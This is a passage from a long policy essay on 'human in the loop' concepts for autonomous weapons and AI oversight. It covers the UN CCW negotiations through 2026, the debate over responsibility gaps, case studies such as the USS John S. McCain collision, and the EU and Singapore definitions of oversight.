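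His reason comes from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically about routine matters, and slowly and deliberately about hard ones. When they reason quickly, they tend to suppress doubt, invent causes, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence. Someone who has to approve a single target that a computer has already chosen will probably reason quickly, while someone who has to choose among several has at least a reason to compare them. The crew of the Vincennes made most of these mistakes about the airliner, although the wrong label came from their colleagues, not the computer.

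Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions of autonomy, from 2015, work as a test when taken in this order: the task, the human's role in it, and the complexity of the machine. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both home in on radar signals. A pilot normally fires a HARM at a radar she already knows about, and the missile is in the air for minutes. The Harpy can circle for hours, looking for radars that nobody has detected. The Harpy worries people more because it also does the searching, not because of how complex its electronics are.

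Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch lawyer who studied how air forces plan their strikes, thought all such tests covered too little of the process. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she described a conventional air attack on a target chosen in advance. Staff had studied the building, checked it against a list of protected sites, estimated the harm to civilians and picked the bomb and its fuse. A commander had approved the attack. The pilot then released a satellite-guided bomb at a set of coordinates, perhaps through cloud, without seeing the target. This ordinary and fairly careful attack would fail a test of meaningful control applied only to the pilot. Ekelhof concluded that control is spread across the whole targeting process and should be looked for there.

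The table applies these tests to five cases. The gun is the invented one with the three-way switch.

| Case | Loop term | Roff and Moyes's conditions | Sharkey's level | Where Ekelhof would look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who presses a button when a light comes on | In | Fails on information | 3 | Whoever decides when the light comes on |
| Gun on approval, 22 seconds | In | Doubtful: there is time, but only the word "hostile" to go on | 3 | Engineers who wrote the rule for "hostile" |
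| Gun on countdown, 2 seconds | On | Fails on time | 4 | The same engineers, and the captain who set the switch |
| Harpy | Out | Probably fails: nobody knows which radar it will hit | 5 | Staff who checked which radars were in the area |
| Pilot with a satellite-guided bomb | In | The pilot alone fails; pilot and planners together may pass | 1 | Planners, lawyers and the commander |

The same loop term describes the pilot and the person at the light, and both know about equally little. They differ because the pilot's colleagues have done the thinking. Ekelhof's argument is therefore strong for planned attacks, which leave a long record of decisions by identifiable people. It is weaker for a target that appears suddenly, because much of the staff work has to happen in minutes. It could also excuse too much, since any army can point to hundreds of people who had some part in an attack, even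 if none of them considered whether the target was a school.

### The American objection

American officials preferred the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 the US delegation told the Geneva talks that an operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if she only pressed a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the system recommended. The Americans used this example to argue that control is the wrong thing to ask for, while Article 36 used nearly the same one to argue that control has to be meaningful.

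The more serious objection was that many existing weapons would fail. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that a definition should start from how people control weapons today. Otherwise it would either condemn weapons that few governments regard as a problem or mean nothing in practice. American bombers of the Second World War are an obvious example of weapons that would fail, because their crews often could not see what they were bombing and could not steer a bomb after releasing it. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Patriot and Phalanx might fail as well, since their automatic modes are meant for attacks that leave people little or no time to deliberate. A government that signed such a rule would then have to give up these missile defences or pretend that they complied.

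One reply is that some existing weapons ought to fail the test. For decades, armies bombed whole cities as if they were one target and used anti-personnel mines. Governments have since outlawed such bombing, and most have banned the mines. But this reply does not work for Phalanx, which even Human Rights Watch did not want to ban.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, gave a better reply in September 2026 by changing what the human is supposed to control. According to an automatic transcript of the talks, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

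On this view, a gunner controls a shell that she cannot call back, because she knows roughly where and when it will land. A Phalanx on a ship in an empty sea is also under control, because little else is likely to cross its path at the speed of a missile. A drone that spent a day searching a province for lorries would not be, since nobody could say beforehand which lorries it would hit or who would be near them. The reply allows most of the weapons the Americans were worried about and still rules some out. However, it does not require a stop button. If a commander can foresee and limit the effects, the attack may go ahead with nobody in or on the loop.

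### From loops to life cycles

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. They held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

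Loop terms were common in these early years, and the Netherlands tried to improve them. A 2015 report by two Dutch advisory bodies contrasted the moment when a weapon selects and attacks its target with a "wider loop", which also includes the earlier decisions about targets, weapons and places. In 2017 the Dutch government told the group that people in the wider loop could exercise meaningful human control even over a weapon that nobody could stop after launch. Ekelhof makes much the same argument. But the loop can be defined so widely that it would include a human for the Harpy and for a landmine.

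In 2018 the group's chair instead described a series of "touchpoints" between humans and machines, running from political direction before development, through research, testing and deployment, to using the weapon, aborting an attack and assessing it afterwards. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under another, "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The quality and extent of this interaction depend on the operational context and the weapon as a whole.

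No government had to change anything to accept this. States that wanted a person to approve every shot could read it as support, and so could states that thought careful programming was enough. The principles did at least refer to people involved other than the operator, which the three loop terms do not.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the group three years to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records. This wording left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador for disarmament, chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text.

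The drafts replaced "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". The November 2024 version prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer had that prohibition. It stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use of the weapons lawful and listed measures that states "should" take. Under this version, using a weapon without enough human control was advised against but not forbidden, unless it also broke an existing rule.

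The measures were fairly concrete, and they cover the four questions better than any loop term does:

| Question | What the December 2025 draft offered |
|---|---|
| Timing | Limits on how long the weapon operates, and a way to deactivate it in time |
| Information | Effects that the users can adequately anticipate; understandable controls; training; steps against automation bias |
| Veto power | Deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself |
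| Responsibility | States and individuals remain accountable, within a responsible human chain of command |

Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody could contact after launch would satisfy that measure if it blew itself up after two hours. The drafters were following the same idea as the ICRC, that a weapon can be limited beforehand even if nobody can interrupt it later. The measure allowed keeping a person on the loop as a means of control but did not require it.

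Delegations could not agree on what the key phrase meant. *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists its meaning among the main technical disputes of the September 2025 session. At the end of that session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was still good enough to start negotiating a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research, more than 70 states took that view a year later. Campaigners kept to their original wording. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) repeated that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control.

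### September 2026: the order of two words

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and its hardest argument was about the paragraph on control. The July draft used the phrase "human judgement and control" and, according to Norway, made clear that this does not necessarily mean constant direct human control. In den Bosch proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". His new text added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects of an attack that it will be lawful.

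The United Nations transcript shows why delegations cared about reversing the words. Israel supported the change because it thought people would tend to read the single phrase "human judgment and control" as ongoing human control of the operating weapon. In its view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, choose its settings and decide to activate it. Israel also objected to the requirement that humans determine the lawfulness of an attack, since this might mean a separate determination for every use.

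Pakistan answered that if "human" modifies only "judgment", a reader might conclude that a machine could exercise the control. It also disliked the phrase "provided they determine", because a state could satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act; a commander can be very careful and still be unable to stop a weapon.

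Ireland suggested that people must remain able to act on their judgments throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. This is the old American objection, and Norway answered it well by arguing that if the law requires a judgment at some point, someone must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that point. Under this rule, the commander of the ship's gun does not need to approve each shot, but if a refugee convoy sails into range, she must reassess and be able to switch the gun off.

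Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed from the list of measures. Norway explained that a weapon could, for example, stop after a set number of attacks until somebody authorised more. This would put a person back in the loop at intervals. It is one of the few proposals in the talks that falls between approving each shot and approving the whole mission once.

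In its comments on the chair's revisions, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control", and to keep the provisions requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) likewise saw those four requirements as part of how the draft implemented the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

Several of these provisions were deleted on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that American and Russian diplomats forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭 2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds from the same investigation that the deleted passages also covered predictability, reliability and ethical considerations. The meeting was closed to outside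 observers and the cameras were off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's public remarks the following week fit this account. Its delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

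### The definition the group adopted

The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. In den Bosch later summarised the control provision as a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, so the group had chosen the reversed order. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that it accepted the phrase only on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase. Even if the provision adds nothing to existing law, it has value because states have now agreed that existing law requires this control and judgment. But a critic could fairly say that the group spent three years on a phrase that some of its members regard as a description of existing law.

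The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system may turn out to matter more. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes it and examines it phrase by phrase. Under it, such a system is a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

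The word "capable" separates this definition from the loop vocabulary. Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The switch on the invented ship's gun determines whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Under the chair's reading, the gun would seem to be an autonomous weapon in all three positions, since it can always fire without anyone's intervention and could kill the passengers of an airliner. South Korea's SGR-A1 would also count if it had the automatic mode that the press reported, even if soldiers never used it. A weapon with a stop button falls in the same category as one without, because both can fire while the human does nothing.

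The chair also dealt with groups of targets, a problem that had troubled the Pentagon. A weapon counts as autonomous if its users name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, but not merely because it attacks a specific group that its users have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon had made the same distinction in 2023, which may have made the chair's version easier for the United States to accept.

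Sari's main worry is the phrase "operating together", which replaced "functionally integrated". Engineers design the parts of an integrated weapon, such as a launcher and its missile, to work with each other. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a different program may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that equipment which is not a weapon could fall under the definition because it might contribute to a targeting cycle, and that nobody could list the parts of such a system in advance. It would also be hard to say who is "operating the system", and therefore whose intervention would count.

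Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report on the talks did not fully reflect their progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The decision to open negotiations belonged to the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all CCW members in November.

### The Review Conference

Russia had already explained its position in September. It considered human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of control. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and hoped the group would remain a forum for discussion.

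The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, from the perspective of someone who wanted a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed alternatives to its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol". By about two o'clock on Saturday morning the supporters had retreated to a text that called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" but did not specify whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text no longer included either.

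States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Løvold's headline blames both the United States and Russia, and he describes both cutting down the text during the week. But the objections he reports from the final night are Russia's, and Stanciuc also attributes the failure to Russia. Because the talks work by consensus, either country can still prevent a binding rule in 2028.

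Løvold concluded that states which want such a rule will have to pursue it elsewhere. The most likely place is the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he published in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A treaty negotiated there could not bind Russia or the United States without their consent. However, the landmine treaty, which campaigners also pursued outside the CCW, changed the behaviour of some countries that never joined it.

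### Where the loop survives

The word "loop" does not appear in the 2019 guiding principles, the December 2025 draft or the 2026 definition. In the September debate, Singapore, Israel, Norway and Pakistan argued at length about whether a person must be able to interrupt a weapon while it is operating. That is the question "on the loop" describes, but they spoke of direct, indirect and constant control. Even "meaningful" had become rare in the drafts, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session whose title referred to the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

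The loop terms have lasted longer in national statements, especially about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made nearly the same commitment that year in a joint paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but used the phrase "human control and involvement".

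The phrase suits a nuclear launch better than air defence, because a launch is a single decision that very few people can take, and nearly everyone wants nothing to happen if they do not act. The word "informing" raises harder questions, because it extends the American promise to the officers who tell the president that an attack is under way. An officer who passes on a computer's warning without being able to check it is in the loop, but her position is close to that of Article 36's person at the light.

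## 2015 to 2023: responsibility for the outcome

The governments that met in Geneva agreed in 2019 that accountability for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, but they did not settle which person should be accountable. People who promise a human in the loop usually assume that this human will be responsible for the outcome, and that this is fair. Some critics reply that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Others expect that somebody will be blamed anyway, often a person who barely controlled the machine.

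### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines a pilotless aircraft with an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead. His argument has five steps:

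1. An army can fight justly only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without this treats its enemies like vermin and gives their relatives no answer.
2. Programmers are responsible if they were negligent. They are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learns and then makes choices they could not predict or control. Parents, similarly, do not answer for what their grown-up children do.
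3. The officer who sends the weapon out does not control those choices either. The more independently it chooses, the less fair it is to blame her.
4. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, and they could punish it only if it could suffer.
5. That leaves nobody to blame, so using such a weapon is unethical.

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* credits the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

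Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point. He compared them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and answers for the deaths if it does. He thought the comparison would fail for weapons that really choose their own targets, but he conceded that the sense in which a machine "could" choose the wrong one "must remain somewhat mysterious".

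The third step depends on that mystery. Suppose the aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers once in 10,000 missions, and artillery hits the wrong people once in 100. If the officer is responsible for the artillery's mistakes, it is hard to see why a smaller risk should excuse her. She would have an excuse if the choice belonged to the machine the way a soldier's choice belongs to the soldier, but then it would seem right to blame the machine.

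Sparrow answers that some cases fall in between, and that child soldiers are an existing example. A child with a rifle makes choices that his commander does not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. The example may support Sparrow's argument less than he wants, because most people do blame the commander, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them in fighting. However, the crime there is using the child at all, so the law on recruitment does not settle who is guilty of a particular killing.

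Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he did not expect the requirement to last because of speed and vulnerable radio links, the same reasons Singer gave two years later. He also noticed that approval does not always remove the problem. Researchers were developing cockpit displays in which software would interpret the radar signals and show the pilot an icon for each aircraft, marked as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong icon is in the loop, but Sparrow asked whether she would still be responsible for the death. The Patriot crews of 2003 had relied on similar icons.

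### Mind the Gap

Campaigners turned this moral problem into a legal one. When it published *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned of an "accountability gap", because prosecutors and victims would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer legally responsible for a robot's actions. Its *Mind the Gap* (2015), produced with the same Harvard clinic, sets out the obstacles to holding each of these parties responsible.

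A commander who deliberately sent a robot to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime, but such cases would be rare. In other cases a prosecutor would have to rely on command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argued that this doctrine is poorly suited to machines. A machine has no criminal intent, so strictly speaking no subordinate has committed a crime. The commander may have had no reason to expect the act, or no time or radio link to stop it, and punishing the robot afterwards would be pointless.

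Programmers and manufacturers would usually escape criminal liability because they neither intended nor foresaw the killing. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to prove a defect in a complex machine, often while living in another country and without money for lawyers. In the United States, victims would also face immunities that protect the armed forces and many of the contractors that build weapons to government specifications.

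Those immunities apply whether or not a weapon is autonomous. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 against the government and companies that helped build Aegis, because the shooting happened in combat. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Although a captain, an admiral and several sailors had been in the loop, the relatives could not get a trial. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave much of the gap in civil law open. Human Rights Watch's point about criminal law is stronger. Prosecutors can try a soldier who shoots prisoners, even if they often don't, but they could not try the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

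### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the public usually blames someone for an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings began to lose lift. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly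 began to lower the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

Elish traces this pattern partly to regulation. For decades, American rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standard does not cover failures in the interaction between pilot and software, so a failed handover looks like the pilot's mistake.

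She was writing about public blame, mostly in the American media, and left legal liability aside. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had worked on it for months before the press reported it.

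Some operators deserve part of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. But the safety driver, whose job was to watch and take over, was probably streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her conviction is easy to defend on its own, but the contrast with Uber's treatment fits Elish's description well.

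### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The destroyer had a new touch-screen bridge system. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed, and the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered a sailor at another console, the lee helm, to take over the speed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent American agency, reconstructed the rest in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). While transferring speed control to the lee helm, a sailor accidentally transferred steering too. The helmsman's controls stopped working, and he thought the ship had lost its steering. The steering worked throughout, but nobody realised which console controlled it. The ship needed some right rudder to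 hold its course, and without it the bow began to swing left. The lee helmsman then tried to slow the ship, but nobody had linked the two throttles on the screen, so only the left propeller slowed and the ship turned left faster. It crossed in front of the tanker, and the two collided at 5:24 a.m., killing ten sailors.

The accidental transfer was possible because the steering was in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard against it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, write that the captain had chosen this mode because the new system was prone to errors, without knowing that it removed the safeguard. The crew were in the loop in the plainest sense, since people gave every steering command, but they did not know who had control of the steering. The safety board called for more automation, recommending that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted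 steering except in an emergency.

The Navy and the board agreed on much of this but ranked the causes differently. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) attributes the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". According to the report, Sanchez had also disregarded advice to station extra, specialised crew in good time, and nobody on the bridge, including him, was properly trained to handle a steering failure on the console. The board put the Navy's lack of oversight first and listed the crew's mistakes as contributing factors.

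The board's 27 findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, make the Navy's emphasis on procedure look incomplete. The written instructions on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between consoles, so following them more closely would not have prevented the first mistake. The lee helmsman was acutely tired, and the design of the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". But the crew also failed to follow other instructions, such as the captain's order to warn nearby ships by radio about a steering failure. Pressing one emergency button would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

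Prosecutors first charged Sanchez with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel. According to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*, they withdrew those charges when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand, lost $6,000 in pay and agreed to retire. According to Stars and Stripes, he told the court, "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable." His second-in-command also received a reprimand, according to Navy Times (2018).

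Chief Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the sailors at the controls, lost a rank although he was not on the bridge that night. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports his testimony that his own training had consisted of about an hour's tutorial and some technical manuals, and that the technicians he had asked for never came. He still said he could have done more.

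The Navy also dismissed the admiral who commanded the Seventh Fleet, but Crootof and colleagues repeat a journalistic finding that none of the people who developed the bridge system or chose to install it faced any known consequences. They note that the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version for its other destroyers. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones.

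Butler comes closest to Elish's description, because the Navy punished him for failing to teach a system that it had hardly taught him. Sanchez fits it less well, because he could have waited until the ship was clear of traffic before moving the controls, or taken his officers' advice about the extra crew.

### Nine roles for a human

Crootof and colleagues, American law professors, think that lawmakers often put a human into an automated decision without saying what the human is for. They list nine possible roles. Some of the examples in the table are theirs.

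| Role | What the human is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors and bias, and adjusting for unusual cases | A doctor sees that a risk score assumes blood transfusions, which her patient refuses |
| Resilience | Taking over or shutting down when the system fails | A pilot recovers from an autopilot's dive |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
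| Dignitary | Sparing people from judgment by a machine alone | A judge passes sentence |
| Accountability | Bearing liability or blame | A doctor answers for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer exists mainly so that a policy can mention one |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
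| Warm body | Keeping a job | A driver stays in an automated lorry |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

One person can have several of these roles, and only some of them are meant to make the decision more accurate. Readers can infer little about a person's duty from the label, as a comparison of the corrective and justificatory roles shows. For example, a clerk in a benefits office is in the loop if her computer flags a claim as fraudulent but the accusation goes out only when she presses "send".

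If the clerk's role is to correct errors, she needs the claimant's records, time to read them and the authority to cancel the accusation. If she accuses an honest person without checking the records, she has failed in her duty. If her role is to justify the decision, she has to understand why the computer flagged the claim and explain the reason to the claimant, but she does not need the power to cancel the accusation. She could then do her job perfectly while an innocent person lost his benefits. An investigator who knew only that there was a human in the loop could not tell whether to blame her.

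Michigan's unemployment agency shows that the choice of role for the human has consequences. Its computer system, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but even if the reviewers caused the whole improvement, they were poor at correcting errors. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a human in every finding of fraud, which would do little for claimants if the human only explained the computer's findings to them.

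Crootof and colleagues think that a person may legitimately be responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise she may be what Elish and a co-author call a liability sponge, a person who is there only to take the blame. The operator of the invented ship's gun is close to this in the approval position. The word "hostile" is enough if the navy only wants somebody to sign for the shot, but she needs more information to catch mistakes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law assign responsibility by the type of arrangement, since many failures are outside the human's control.

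### The commander who authorised the weapon

Armed forces answer most of these worries by holding that the commander who authorises a weapon remains responsible for it wherever the operator is. This position treats the use of the weapon as the commander's own act, like ordering an artillery strike, so it does not rely on the doctrine of command responsibility that Human Rights Watch examined. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, makes a related reply to Sparrow, arguing that the chain of command already divides responsibility among decision makers at different levels and can do the same for autonomous weapons.

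The answer works well when the commander could have expected the harm. If the captain of the hypothetical ship sets the gun to "free" under a busy air route and it shoots down an airliner, she is responsible even if she was asleep at the time.

Suppose instead that she has checked the charts and the nearest air route is 200 kilometres away. The gun has passed every test, and the navy has just installed an approved software update. The update has a flaw, missed in testing, that makes the gun classify some badly damaged aircraft as missiles. An airliner loses an engine and its radio, leaves its route and comes down towards the ship, and the gun destroys it. The gun would have misclassified the airliner even if she had switched it to "approval". The captain neither intended the deaths nor had any reason to expect them, so a court could hardly convict her.

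Someone in the chain of command may still be responsible. If the officials who approved the update skipped a standard test, they are at fault. If everyone was careful, the deaths were an accident, and Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so a single case like this does not prove his point. A second case would be different, because any commander who left the gun on "free" without a repair after it had shot down one damaged airliner would be accepting a known risk.

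Champagne and Tonkens would close the remaining gap with what they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow objected that it is unfair to blame an officer for choices she did not control, and her consent weakens that objection. Her consent also creates some of the deterrence that Human Rights Watch thought would be missing, because an officer who might lose her career over a hidden flaw would demand more tests before she signed. But the victims' relatives would be punishing someone who had done nothing wrong, and she could not tell them why the weapon mistook an airliner for a missile. The signer's rank also matters. If an admiral could delegate the signing to a lieutenant, the lieutenant would become a moral crumple zone despite having consented.

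In each version of the case, the captain's responsibility depends on what she authorised and what she could have known. The position of the gun's switch matters only because she authorised it. This is partly why some critics now want to speak of human responsibility instead of loops.

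## 2019 to 2026: civilian AI guidelines and AI agents

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which recommended human oversight for all kinds of AI, including software that screens job applicants. The group kept the older terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and added "human in command". Singapore had published its own guidelines three months earlier.

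The phrase "human in the loop" already had several civilian meanings. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced it to a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory, seven years before Pedelty's review. By 1988 it could mean a simulation in which real people took part, and by the early 1990s machine-learning researchers used it for people who train an algorithm. In none of these uses was the human there to protect anyone. The engineers of the 1950s thought of the human as a component and wanted to keep it as simple as an amplifier.

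Anderson and Fort object that the European definitions drop people who work as components of a system and keep only those who oversee it. A warehouse worker who walks to whichever shelf the software assigns her is part of an automated system but does not oversee it. None of the European terms describes her, although her situation may be a more pressing ethical problem than the overseer's.

### What the definitions require

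| Term | EU expert group, 2019 | Singapore, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human can intervene in every decision cycle | Nothing happens until a human acts |
| On the loop, or over the loop | A human can intervene in the design cycle and monitors the system while it runs | A human monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected happens |
| Out of the loop | Not defined | No human oversight of the decisions and no override |
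| In command | A human oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decides when and how to use it | Not defined |

The European experts defined in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which means a person must be able to intervene but does not have to. Under this definition, a system that acts by itself unless somebody stops it could therefore have a human in the loop, whereas the same arrangement in a weapon would put the human on the loop. The experts added that intervention in every cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

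Lawyers have explained this definition in incompatible ways. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it involves human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which would run from design to retirement. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* takes it to mean that a person must consciously complete the process. A bank could satisfy the first reading with a few meetings a year, but the second could require a signature on every application.

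The European definition of "on the loop" is weaker than the military one because it does not mention stopping the system. The person watches the system run and can change its design. The power to override a decision appears under "in command", as something the person in charge may choose to provide.

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from the country's data protection regulator, the PDPC, adds an information requirement to the usual definition of in the loop. In its example, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses but makes the final decision. The AI has to give her enough information to make an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. The operator of the invented ship's gun, who sees only a track and the word "hostile", would not meet this definition even in the approval position.

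The meaning of "over the loop" changed between 2018 and 2020. In a primer for its June 2018 discussion paper, PDPC (2018) described a person over the loop as someone who has already made a choice and relies on the system to suggest ways of carrying it out. The discussion paper led to the first edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). By 2020, the term meant a supervisor who could take control. The 2020 edition illustrates it with satellite navigation, which fits the 2018 wording better. A driver who picks one of several suggested routes and then steers the car is in the loop under the newer definitions, because the car does not move unless she drives it.

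### Choosing by harm

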